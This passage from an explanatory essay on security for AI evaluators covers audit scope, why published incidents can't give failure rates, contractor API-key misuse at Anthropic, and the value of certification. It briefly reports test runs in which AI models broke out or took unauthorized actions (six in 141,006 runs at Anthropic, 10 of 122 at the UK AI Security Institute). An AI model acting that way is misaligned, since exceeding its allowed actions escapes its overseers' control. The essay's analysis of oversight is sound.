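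A Type 2 report with the same boundary would still have excluded the researcher's personal server. OpenAI has Type 2 audits, but malware in a software package still reached two employees' devices that lacked the latest settings. The audits could still be accurate, because they offer reasonable assurance and can't guarantee that every device is up to date. A developer choosing between two evaluators should check what each audit covered before considering its type.

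### Why published incidents can't give failure rates

Incident reports describe real failures, but ranking organizations by their number of reports would be misleading because an incident becomes public only if people notice and disclose it.

METR published its two incidents in detail, but that doesn't mean evaluators with no published incidents are safer. For example, if two evaluators each have ten incidents in a year, one with good logs might notice nine and publish them all, while the other notices two and publishes one. The first would look nine times worse, although both failed equally often and the first is much better at finding its mistakes.

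Failures can easily go unnoticed, even at large companies. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents in Irregular's tests. That may be too strong, because a later routine review could have found them, but Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

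In another case, a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April and that the company contained the access within 90 minutes. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it had given access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. Bloomberg also reported unauthorized use of that model through a contractor in April, but it is unclear whether this was the same incident.

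Anthropic did not have to publish all of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the report moderately improved his view of the company, provided it was not silently omitting the worst. Readers can't check whether it was, but if they punish every disclosure, organizations will learn to disclose less.

Legal reporting duties help only partly, because a regulator may know about incidents that the public doesn't. OpenAI's framework describes how staff investigate a possible safety incident and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive system for publicly reporting the misuse and exploitation of AI models, and proposed a trial in which companies share information about access-related incidents.

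Even with complete disclosure, a failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tests, keys or employees. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about 0.004%. The UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. These rates are almost no help in judging which organization is more careful, because the institute deliberately gave its models internet access, used different models and counted a broader range of actions.

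Published incidents are better evidence of how controls fail. One well-documented theft is enough to show that a key on a personal server can be outside the reach of every laptop control. An administrator can check for the same weakness without knowing how common it is.

### Is certification just paperwork?

Critics of security certification say that it rewards organizations for writing documents. METR's audit offers some support for this criticism. The same vendor-management program appears six times, under different headings of the standard. Under one control, METR notifies customers of important system changes through its website, which would suit a software company better than a nonprofit whose own staff are the platform's only users. The audited organization also writes the description that the auditor judges, and normally chooses and pays the auditor.

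Reviews of AI safety frameworks can have the same weakness. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review, about once a year, whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review won't judge "substantive outcomes," so a reviewer could confirm that every risk report came out on time without asking whether the models were secure.

To pass even a Type 1 audit, an organization has to decide who does what. METR's report, for example, identifies who closes departing employees' accounts and describes senior managers briefing the board on security at least once a year. Before an audit, a small nonprofit may have none of this in writing, and people may assume that whoever set up an account will remember to close it. Even the NSA, with far more money, didn't know how many people had privileged access when Snowden took its documents. An auditor's request for a list of those people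 is especially useful when the organization can't produce one.

Certification is therefore worth having for an evaluator that handles unreleased models, mainly because it makes people assign duties and keep records. It becomes harmful if managers treat the certificate as proof of security, or if collecting screenshots for the auditor leaves nobody time to look for forgotten servers. A five-person group working with public models could get much of the benefit from a two-page list of duties that a colleague checks every quarter.

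An evaluator can also trace where a sensitive item is used, including on systems the audit doesn't cover. Once a month, an administrator picks an API key, asks the developer which network addresses have used it, and matches each address to a machine and its owner. If nobody recognizes an address, the key may be on a machine outside the audited system, or it may have been stolen.
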